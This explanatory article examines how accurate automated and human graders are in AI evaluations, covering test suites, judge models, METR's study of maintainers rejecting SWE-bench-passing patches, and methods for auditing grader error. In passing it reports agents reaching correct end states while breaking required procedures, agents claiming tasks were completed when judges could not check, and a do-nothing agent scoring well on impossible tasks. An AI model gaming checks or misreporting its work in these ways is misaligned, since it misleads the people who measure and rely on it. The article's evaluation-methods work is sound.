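# How reliable automated and human graders are as measures of task success in AI evaluations

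## What a pass label is and how it can be wrong

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks given to an AI system to measure what it can do. Most evaluations produce a single figure, such as 72%, which is the share of attempts counted as successes. A grader, which may be software, a list of correct answers, another AI model or a person, determines whether each attempt passes or fails. This decision is called a verdict. Evaluators collect thousands of verdicts because they are cheap to produce, but a verdict can be wrong about whether the system did the task.

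### From one attempt to a published score

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software problems, illustrates how an evaluation gets from task to score. Each task gives an agent a report of a problem in a real open-source Python project and a copy of the project's code. The agent is a language model plus software that lets it open files, edit them and run commands over many steps. It reads the report, looks for the fault and changes some code. When it stops, a program runs the project's tests on the changed code. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an attempt passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already worked. The evaluator runs the agent on all 500 problems and publishes the fraction that it passes.

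The survey *Work Agents* (2026) distinguishes the evaluation method, which judges each task, from the metric, which aggregates the judgments. Aggregation cannot correct a bad judgment, and it makes one harder to find because a reader of the published percentage doesn't see the individual judgments.

Errors can also enter before the grader runs. Anthropic describes a problem that an audit found in Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks for agents. If the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests look in one particular place, a competent agent can fail through no fault of its own. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, say such a task reflects guesswork and no longer measures capability.

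### Five kinds of grader

Most benchmarks have graded outputs by comparing them with a stored answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching, 17.1% used a language model as a grader and 13.0% used human ratings. Many benchmarks used more than one method.

A test suite runs the program that the AI system wrote on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. For a function that sorts names, the tests might supply five lists and check the order of the results. The tests only show how the function behaves on those five lists, so a function that crashes on an empty list still passes if none of the five is empty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a serious case in KernelBench, which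 asks for code that runs on graphics processors. Its tests varied the numbers in the input but never the input's shape or its layout in memory, and the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

An answer key lists the accepted answer to each question. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, software compares the model's final number with the one in the key. The comparison ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess passes. A correct answer in an unexpected form may fail, as happened on CORE-Bench, where the grader expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. The key can also be wrong, because people write it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) distinguishes the annotator, who labels the data beforehand, from the evaluator, who assesses the output afterwards. An annotator's mistake affects the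 grading of every model later tested on that question.

A state check inspects the environment after the agent finishes. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with the message "Your flight has been booked". The check ignores the message and looks for a reservation in the database. It doesn't show how the reservation got there. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that agents broke the required procedure in 27% to 78% of reported successes while still reaching the correct end state. A state check also may not show whether the result depended on target information that the agent picked up along the way, which *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) treats as a separate question to audit.

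A judge model is a language model that reads an attempt and returns a verdict, usually using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Evaluators use judge models when many different answers would be acceptable. For instance, a judge model can assess whether a customer-service agent explained a refund clearly, which can't be done by comparing strings. But if the judge receives only the conversation, and the agent writes that the refund went through, the judge has no independent evidence of the payment. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* cites research in which judge models were unreliable at detecting false claims of completion. El Filali and Bedar add that a judge's verdicts inherit the biases of the model behind it.

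Human graders range from casual users who vote for the better of two chatbot answers to specialists who score work in their own field. A physician reading a chatbot's advice on a rash might notice a danger missing from the rubric. Human judgment is also the usual standard for calibrating judge models. But El Filali and Bedar warn that preference votes can favor long or assertive answers over accurate ones, and that expert annotation is too slow and costly for continuous use. Reviewers who read a program without running it can also judge only whether it looks right.

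### Comparing verdicts with something better

To learn how often a grader errs, an evaluator needs more trustworthy labels for the same attempts. The evaluator treats these reference labels as true and compares the grader's labels with them. Medical researchers similarly judge a quick test against the best diagnosis available. A panel of experts might supply the reference labels, but experts can be wrong too, and some of their errors will then look like the grader's.

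The best source is a verified outcome, a direct check that the system did the task. Examples include checking the final contents of a database, having a computer check a proof line by line, and testing a designed molecule in a laboratory. A grader that inspects the environment's state may therefore already deliver verified outcomes, provided the task consisted of producing that state. If the task is to book a flight, for example, a reservation for the right passenger on the right flight shows that it was done. The final state is less conclusive in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. There, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the expected final state is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that an agent that does nothing passes every one of these. It scored 38% on the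 airline tasks, ahead of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 35%. The unchanged database verifies that no improper change took place, but not that the agent understood the fare rules or told the customer anything.

Once each attempt has both a verdict and a reference label, four combinations are possible. The numbers below are invented, for 100 attempts.

| | Task done (reference label) | Task not done (reference label) | Total |
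|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's verdict: pass | 54 correct passes | 6 false passes | 60 |
| Grader's verdict: fail | 6 false fails | 34 correct fails | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A false pass is an attempt that the grader passed although the system did not do the task. A false fail is an attempt that the grader failed although the system did the task. The grader's sensitivity is the share of truly successful attempts that it passes, here 54 of 60, or 90%. Its specificity is the share of truly failed attempts that it fails, here 34 of 40, or 85%. Both rates are needed because a grader that passes everything has a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of zero.

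In this example, the raw pass rate (the share of attempts that the grader passed) and the true success rate (the share in which the system did the task) are both 60%. The published score is correct even though 12 of the 100 labels are wrong, because the six false passes offset the six false fails. Anyone who reads the failed attempts to find out what the model is bad at will spend some of that time on successful work, and treating all 60 passes as finished work means accepting six failed attempts.

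This balance does not hold when the model changes. Suppose the same grader, with the same two rates, scores a weaker model that succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts. It passes 18 of the 20 successes and 12 of the 80 failures, so the raw pass rate is 30%. For a stronger model that succeeds in 80 attempts, it passes 72 successes and 3 failures, so the raw pass rate is 75%. The raw rate is ten points too high for the weaker model and five points too low for the stronger one, which shrinks the true gap of 60 points to 45. The ratio of the measured gap to the true gap, 0.75, equals the grader's Youden's J, which is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. An evaluator who knows both rates can estimate the true success rate from the raw pass rate.

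Real benchmarks produce both false passes and false failures. The do-nothing agent on τ-bench received false passes. On OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points. CORE-Bench also understated performance. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, then 95% after researchers fixed the grading, clarified the tasks and gave the agent a less restrictive setup, so the rounding problem accounts for only part of the increase.

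### Capability studies and scaling studies

A capability study estimates what an AI system can do in some area. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, describes capability evaluations as tests that measure how well models perform certain tasks. The simplest result is a pass rate, but some studies convert the pass-or-fail verdicts into another quantity.

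METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, does this with its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the calculation. A model typically makes eight attempts at each of about 230 tasks, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve for the probability of success:

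p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. The calculation uses no information about the model except its record of passes and fails.

A false fail can raise such an estimate rather than lower it. As an experiment, METR changed the data for Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, so that every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. The model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower and stretched it toward long tasks. METR was examining the curve and did not suggest that those labels were wrong, but false fails on the same tasks would have had the same effect.

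A scaling study asks how performance changes as developers spend more of some resource, usually computing power, and often tries to predict the performance of a larger system from smaller ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers. They set aside 1,000 problems and, every 100 training steps, had the model answer each one 16 times. Every point on their graph is thus an average of 16,000 verdicts. They modeled the pass rate R at an amount of computing C as

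R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the amount of computing that brings half of the total gain, and B sets the steepness. For an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve on the first 50,000 hours of processor time and extended it to 100,000. The later results followed the prediction closely.

That success shows that the score was predictable, but it is weaker evidence that the labels were correct, because the same grading procedure produced the points on both sides of the 50,000-hour mark. If a grader passed only 95% of correct answers and no wrong ones, the measured curve could not rise above 0.95, and the fitted ceiling would reflect the limits of both the grader and the training method. Other scaling studies also depend on the accuracy of their labels. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative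 Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) relates pass rates to the computing used in a model's initial training, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits benchmark scores against hours of reinforcement learning.

### Wrong labels and chance variation

Language models produce their output partly at random, so the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of a task and 0.10 on another, although the researchers restored the software to the same starting state each time. Both scores may be accurate, since the two attempts differed.

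In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores on a whole benchmark vary between identical runs. They combined three models, two agent programs and two settings for the randomness of the output, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The scores varied even at temperature zero, which should in theory remove randomness. An announced improvement of two or three points from a single run may therefore be luck. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

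More attempts reduce this kind of uncertainty but not grading error. The stronger invented model above has a true success rate of 80% and a raw pass rate of 75%. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the raw pass rate is about 4.3 points with 100 attempts and 0.43 points with 10,000. The larger study's estimate would be more precise but still about five points too low.

Repeated attempts can make false passes more damaging. Some studies report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a model cannot do a task, but the grader wrongly passes 5% of its attempts. The chance of at least one pass in ten independent attempts is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

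An evaluator can separate the two sources of variation by saving an attempt and grading it again. If the verdict changes, the grader is inconsistent, which can happen with judge models and with people. A grader that repeats its verdict may still be wrong. For example, a fixed program will reject 96.12 every time. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes more generally that a deterministic grader's agreement with itself is no evidence of validity. NAAIMES recommends both running several trials per item, to measure the variation between attempts, and comparing automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample.

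## Deciding what counts as success before choosing a grader

How closely a grader agrees with human judgment depends on the question the humans answer. For a change to a software project, they could judge whether it passes the project's tests, whether it resolves the problem a user reported, or whether the project's maintainers would accept it. A change can meet one of these standards and miss another, so an evaluator must choose a standard before counting a grader's false passes and false fails. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, and to say what the definition leaves out, before they develop or run an evaluation.

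### Three standards for a software patch

In an open-source project, outside contributors propose a change, called a patch, by submitting a pull request. Maintainers review it and either merge it into the shared code or ask for revisions. They check that the code works, and may also check whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and comes with tests and documentation.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with this kind of review. The researchers took 18 issues (bug reports or feature requests) from two large projects. Human developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the tests and passed them in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

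All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had documentation problems, three had formatting problems, two had other quality problems and one had a functional fault. The reviewers estimated that fixing each one would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the average time the original developers had needed for a whole task. These were rough estimates by people who had not written the original code, and both projects have unusually high standards.

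One issue asked for a function that cuts text without splitting emoji and other compound characters. The agent's function passed a thorough set of 26 tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human version. But a maintainer would have sent the patch back because the agent had ignored a helper function already in the project, and its documentation and tests were inadequate.

It is harder to say whether another of the agent's patches resolved its issue. A user had asked for Hypothesis, a Python library that generates sample data for tests, to accept type aliases (alternative names for data types). The agent's code handled ordinary aliases but failed two tests because it ignored custom generators that users had registered for an alias. The request didn't mention custom generators, although a comment below it suggested treating aliases much like an existing feature. METR recorded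 a functional failure, but a reviewer judging only by the user's request might have passed the patch.

In a third case, the agent's function returned the list it had processed, while the human version returned nothing, and neither the tests nor the instructions specified which to do. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends settling such differences by the stated requirements of the issue, so a departure from the human's solution is not automatically an error. OpenAI also notes that problem descriptions, merged code and tests do not always match, because people originally wrote them for collaboration.

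Maintainers sometimes merge code that doesn't work, so their acceptance is not simply a stricter version of the other two standards. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. On the main workload, 18 delivered the improvement and 9 produced no significant gain or slowed the software down. For 17 of the 28 patches that came with usable tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was no evidence of a speedup. The reference label for a claim about speed therefore has to come from measuring speed.

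### METR's review by project maintainers

In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush asked four maintainers to review patches for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Two were from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

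The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI. The reviews took place on GitHub, where the projects normally review patches, in private copies of each project as it stood when the issue was open. Maintainers received patches for the same issue in separate batches, and METR found no sign that they became harsher or more lenient when they saw an issue again.

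For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated from 0 to 100% how far it had progressed toward being mergeable. The researchers asked maintainers to judge patches as they would in real life, but to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any. Maintainers also lacked continuous integration, the automatic service that runs a project's tests and style checks on each submission, so the researchers told them that the patches had passed tests.

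The maintainers accepted about 68% of the human patches, although their projects had already merged all of them. METR attributes this partly to subjective judgment about the final details. The maintainers rated the average human patch about 90% of the way to mergeable, and rated about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way there. So they considered at least half of the human patches they rejected nearly finished. The artificial setting may also have led to some rejections, since the issues were old and the usual automatic checks were missing.

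To allow for this noise, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%, which means they accept the model's patches half as often as the human ones. The test-based score stays the same because all the human patches pass the tests.

This calculation treats 68% as the maintainers' sensitivity and assumes that they never accept a bad patch and are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. If some of them recognized the human patches and went easier on them, the 68% is too high and the adjusted AI scores are too low. With only 47 patches, the baseline also has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. A raw acceptance rate of 34% would be adjusted to 62% using the lower figure and 42% using the higher one. METR's published confidence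 intervals do not include this uncertainty.

### The gap between tests and maintainers

With five models and 95 issues, there were about 475 attempts, and 265 of them (roughly 56%) passed the tests. The main analysis counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. The raw acceptance rate was about 21%, which is 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate. Dividing 21% by 0.68 gives 31%, which reduces the gap to about 25 points. METR's exact calculation gives an adjusted gap of 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

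Even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The rejected patches count as false passes if success means acceptance by maintainers, but not if it means passing the tests.

The benchmark's tests might also reject patches that maintainers would accept. To check for such false fails, METR looked at the maintainers' reviews of the 31 patches that had failed the tests. These covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them, or 3.7%. Correcting for that rate hardly changed the results. The low rate is plausible because, according to Epoch AI, three annotators had screened each task in the benchmark for unclear descriptions and unsuitable tests. But the sample is too small to rule out a true rate as high as 19%, and METR did not choose the 31 patches at random.

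The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect either the project's stricter standards or the reviewer's.

### Faulty code and poor code

The maintainers reject patches for three main reasons. A patch may have a core functionality failure, meaning it does not correctly resolve the issue. It may resolve the issue but break something elsewhere in the project. Or it may have poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, even if it works.

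The first two kinds of rejection reveal faults that the tests missed, so those patches are false passes even for an evaluator who cares only about working software. A patch rejected for quality is a false pass only if success includes being acceptable to the maintainers. The 24.2-point gap includes both functional and quality rejections, so it doesn't measure how often the tests missed bugs. Still, The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the researchers called functional errors "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections.

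Recording why patches fail also shows improvement that a single pass rate would not show. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many more of Opus 4's patches passed the tests and failed only on quality. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality.

The standard for success can also affect how models compare. Opus 4, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 produced almost the same number of patches that passed the tests (60, 61 and 63), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

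### Progress over time and time horizons

METR also found that the adjusted maintainer acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points per year more slowly than the test pass rate. With a standard error of 5.5, this difference is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Leaving out GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark at its release, reduces the difference to 4.1 points per year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, maintainer acceptance rose faster than the test pass rate. The average gap between the two rates remains in both cases.

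Five models are too few to support the claim in Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. The post fitted several lines to the acceptance rates, each time leaving out one model and predicting its result from the others. A flat line had a smaller squared error (0.0100) than METR's gentle upward slope (0.0129), but with so few points this can easily happen by chance. Commenters on the LessWrong version pointed out that the sample mixed mid-sized and flagship models and ended before several strong releases. The shift from failed tests to quality complaints was also an improvement, although it left the acceptance rate almost unchanged.

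The researchers then converted both sets of verdicts into 50% time horizons, using SWE-bench's own estimates of how long each issue takes a person. These estimates are ranges, so the researchers took the geometric mean of each. For example, 15 minutes to an hour became 30 minutes.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
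| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Sonnet 4.5, METR describes the difference in time horizon as roughly sevenfold. This is much larger than the difference in pass rates because success on SWE-bench falls only gradually as tasks get longer. For example, under the time horizon formula given earlier, with an invented steepness of β = 0.5, a model that succeeds on 60% of 30-minute tasks has a time horizon of about 68 minutes. If its success rate falls to 40%, the horizon drops to about 13 minutes.

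The exact values deserve little weight. SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths, so the researchers had to extend the fitted curves beyond most of the data to find the 50% point. A 50% acceptance rate is also a demanding threshold, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR considers it well supported that the tests greatly overstate the time horizon, but draws no conclusion about its growth rate. The confidence interval for the difference in doubling time runs from −158 months to 2 months.

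How long the gap lasts depends on how fast AI capabilities grow. According to The Decoder, study co-author Becker said that they double every three to six months, so that even a tenfold shortfall closes quickly. At that pace, a model with an 8-minute horizon would reach 50 minutes in roughly 8 to 16 months. This assumes that performance judged by the maintainers' standard doubles as fast as performance on tests, which the study could not establish.

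### Objections to the maintainers' standard

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found that agents' pull requests succeeded when the agents responded to reviewers and moved toward what the reviewers expected. The rejection of a first draft is therefore weak evidence that an agent could not produce an acceptable patch. METR doesn't claim that agents can't, and it expects that better instructions could remove many of the quality problems. The human patches that set the 68% baseline were finished versions, so the study doesn't compare AI and human first drafts.

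The lack of continuous integration made the reviews less realistic, and its effect on the result is unclear. Maintainers did not have the usual automatic checks to help them find faults, but agents also could not use those checks to correct their formatting before human review. The instruction to overlook missing tests clearly favored the agents. In the 2025 comparison, all four patches that had passed had inadequate tests.

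Some practitioners object to counting style at all. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the software company Azul said that good or bad style comes down to the maintainer's opinion, which is a reason to report quality separately. He also suggested that some rejections indicate a shortage of tests, which supports the finding that tests miss functional faults. The researchers partly addressed the problem of taste by counting a patch as successful if its maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The models' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores.

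The models in the study are also old by now. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommends abandoning the benchmark, because models have increasingly encountered its tasks in training. FrontierCode, a benchmark with tasks and grading criteria from the maintainers of 36 open-source projects, provides more recent evidence. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 led with a score of 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition, which built the benchmark and reported these figures, also sells its own coding agent. The scores show that much newer models still had difficulty meeting maintainers' standards, but the tasks differ too much from METR's to show whether the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments had narrowed.

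FrontierCode handles the mixture of function and style by dividing its criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge if unmet, and non-blockers. A patch passes if it meets every blocker. It also receives a score, which is zero if it misses any blocker and otherwise a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Readers need to know which of the two measures they are seeing, since Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* plots the score and omits the pass rate.

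### Writing a criterion that two reviewers would apply alike

Anthropic proposes that a task is well defined if two experts working independently would reach the same verdict. One FrontierCode task shows how a criterion can fail this test. The agent had to add a new function and use it for every warning message in a program. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text either way, but the maintainer treated this as a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A reviewer who read the instructions differently could have accepted one call per message.

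Evaluators differ on how much the task instructions should spell out. Anthropic recommends that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. Lu and colleagues keep descriptions short and expect the agent to infer what the maintainer wants from the code and the project's guidelines, as a human contributor would. Both approaches can be fair, but the second measures both coding ability and the ability to infer unstated requirements. An evaluator who chooses it should include both in the definition of success.

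The following procedure combines these recommendations:

1. State the claim that the score is meant to support. "The agent can fix bugs" requires patches that work. "The agent saves maintainers time" requires patches that they would accept, and the criterion should say whether the agent may revise its work after feedback.

2. List the conditions for success and mark which ones are essential. Keep separate records for different kinds of condition, as the video-editing company Descript does for its agent. According to Anthropic, Descript asks whether the agent avoided breaking things, did what the user asked and did it well.

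3. Describe each essential condition as something that a reviewer can observe. Microsoft (2026) warns that a phrase such as "uses the SDK correctly", where an SDK is a kit of programming tools, lets a judge model fill in its own idea of "correctly". In the example above, "uses the new function for warnings" could become "every line of every warning goes through the new function".

4. Check that the agent can learn of each condition from the task description or from material it can reasonably be expected to consult.

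5. Apply the criterion to a few solutions written for the purpose. A known good solution should pass, and so should a valid one that takes a different approach. A deliberately incomplete solution should fail. FrontierCode's task authors write the last two kinds to find criteria that are too rigid or too easy to satisfy.

6. Have two reviewers grade the same small set of attempts without consulting each other. Wherever they disagree, find the words that they read differently and rewrite them. Fix the wording before grading the attempts that will count.

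7. Choose a grader for each condition. Tests can check what the program prints, while its readability may need a person or a judge model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation can push evaluators toward whatever a machine can easily score, so a condition should not disappear from the list because it is hard to automate.

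## Drawing an audit sample and measuring the grader's error

Once evaluators have defined success, they can measure how often the grader is wrong. Labeling every attempt by hand would give the exact error rate but make the grader pointless. Evaluators therefore label a small share of the attempts, called the audit sample, and use it to estimate the grader's error rate across all of them. A badly drawn sample can make a poor grader look excellent, and labeling more attempts drawn the same way doesn't fix this.

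### Drawing and labeling the sample

The first step is to write down the reference standard: the criterion for success, what evidence the reviewers may consult, and what they should do when they can't decide. An evaluator who writes these rules after seeing the grader's verdicts may skew them in the grader's favor.

The evaluator then finalizes the list of attempts and draws a random sample from each of two groups, or strata: passed attempts and failed attempts. A single random sample of the whole list would also be valid, but if a model passes 95% of its attempts, a sample of 200 would include only about ten failures. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues recommend also including uncertain cases, such as attempts that barely passed or failed, in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026).

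The strata can be finer than pass and fail. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, drew 240 of 1,440 graded outputs for human review. It took equal numbers from four levels of difficulty and spread them across four bands of automatic score, including one for scores of exactly zero. Zero-scoring outputs stayed eligible even when the agent had delivered no file, because a judge's error matters most there. No task could supply more than two outputs, so a few odd tasks could not dominate the sample.

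Reviewers should not see the grader's verdict, because it can sway their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers marked the themes in excerpts from community conversations. The labels chosen by a majority of unaided workers overlapped with GPT-4's labels by 40%. When other workers saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the overlap was 81% to 87%. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive labels that are right with the share of true positives that it finds, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its own labels were the same. The task was subjective and the workers were not specialists, so an expert checking whether a file exists would probably be harder to sway, but hiding the verdict takes almost no effort.

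Other information can sway a reviewer too. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had people judge whether job advertisements offered remote work. When a reader could see the salary, their labels varied with pay about three times as steeply as labels made without it, although the evidence for this difference was not conclusive. By the same reasoning, an evaluator should also hide which model made each attempt. The reviewers then label the attempts in random order, and the evaluator compares their labels with the verdicts only after they finish.

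### A worked example

Suppose a grader passed 600 of 1,000 attempts and failed 400. The evaluator audits 100 passes and 100 fails, chosen at random, and finds that the grader was wrong on 15 of the passes and 5 of the fails.

| Grader's verdict | All attempts | Audited | Verdict right | Verdict wrong | Attempts each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 600 | 100 | 85 | 15 | 6 |
| Fail | 400 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 4 |

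The last step is to weight the labels back to the full set. Each audited pass stands for six attempts and each audited fail for four, which gives these estimates:

- correct passes: 85 × 6 = 510
- false passes: 15 × 6 = 90
- false fails: 5 × 4 = 20
- correct fails: 95 × 4 = 380

The system therefore did the task in about 510 + 20 = 530 attempts, for a true success rate of 53% rather than 60%. The grader's sensitivity is 510/530, or 96%, and its specificity is 380/470, or 81%.

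Without the weights, the estimates would be wrong. The reviewers found 90 successes among the 200 attempts they read, or 45%, but that rate depends on the evaluator's choice to read as many fails as passes. The unweighted specificity would be 95/110, or 86%, which is too high.

The margin of error comes from the same two groups. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the variance of such an estimate as a sum over the strata. Each stratum adds its squared share of all attempts times the variance of its own estimate. Here that is

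0.6² × (0.85 × 0.15)/100 + 0.4² × (0.05 × 0.95)/100 = 0.000459 + 0.000076 = 0.000535

The standard error is the square root, 0.0231. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 4.5 points either way, from 48.5% to 57.5%. The raw pass rate of 60% is outside that interval.

This calculation leaves out a factor in Choi and colleagues' formula that narrows the interval when a sizable part of each group has been read. Including it shrinks the interval to 4.1 points, but the interval then applies only to these 1,000 attempts. To estimate how the model would do on new attempts of the same kind, an evaluator also has to allow for chance variation in the original 1,000. If the attempts are independent, that widens the interval to about 5 points.

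A simple random sample of 200, drawn without using the verdicts, would have had an interval of 6.9 points. Even a flawed grader therefore reduces the labeling needed, because its verdicts sort the attempts into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed.

Splitting the labels equally between the groups made the estimate of the success rate slightly less precise than it could have been. Auditing 120 passes and 80 fails, in proportion to the groups' sizes, would have given an interval of 4.3 points. The split matters more when the groups differ greatly in size. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test, grouping the answers by how confident the model said it was. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.46 points when each group got labels in proportion to its size.

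The grader's error rates are less certain than the success rate. If 5 of 100 audited fails are wrong, the true share of wrong fails could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. With the other figures held fixed, sensitivity would be 98% at the low end of that range and 92% at the high end. An evaluator who mainly wants to know how many successes the grader misses should audit more fails.

*Grading the Grader* (2026) recommends publishing such an audit next to the automatic score. Readers of this audit would need both pass rates, the interval, the two error rates and the number of attempts audited in each group. Using the error rates to correct another model's score requires the further assumption that the grader errs at the same rates on that model's attempts.

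### What an audit of selected cases misses

Many evaluators check only the passes, since a false pass inflates the published score. In the worked example, they would learn that 85% of the passes, or about 510 attempts, were real successes. But with the 400 fails unchecked, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 51%, if every fail was graded correctly, to about 91%, if every fail was graded wrongly. Auditing only the passes can't establish sensitivity or specificity either, because both depend on how many of the fails were graded correctly.

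Farahat's study shows how misleading it can be to check only a model's positive labels. A language model labeled 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not. It flagged as remote fewer than 1% of the jobs that the comparison data recorded as non-remote, and most of those were actually remote. A check of only the flagged advertisements would therefore have found few errors, but the model had missed 55% of the remote jobs. It tended to miss long advertisements that mentioned remote work only once, and these were for better-paid jobs. As a result, the labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. Similarly, a grader's passes could be reliable even if it failed most of the successful attempts that took an unusual route, and only an audit of the fails would reveal those errors.

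Those errors take a lot of labeling to find when fails greatly outnumber passes. In the largest group of unflagged advertisements, one label could represent 300 records, so a single mistake by a reader changed the estimate substantially.

Some benchmarks include a check in their scoring that can only lower scores. *OmniStepBench* (2026) uses fixed rules to flag suspicious positive scores, such as credit for an empty output, and sends them to a second judge model. It changes a score to zero if the second judge finds it unsupported and leaves all other scores unchanged. This removes some false passes but does not correct false fails.

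Checking only suspicious cases does not give the overall error rate. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which several models gave the same answer but the answer key gave a different one. An automated check confirmed that the key was wrong for 238 of 998 flagged questions, or 24%. The researchers did not apply this rate to the benchmarks as a whole, because they had picked the questions for being doubtful. The key may also be wrong on some unflagged questions, since models can make the same mistake as the key.

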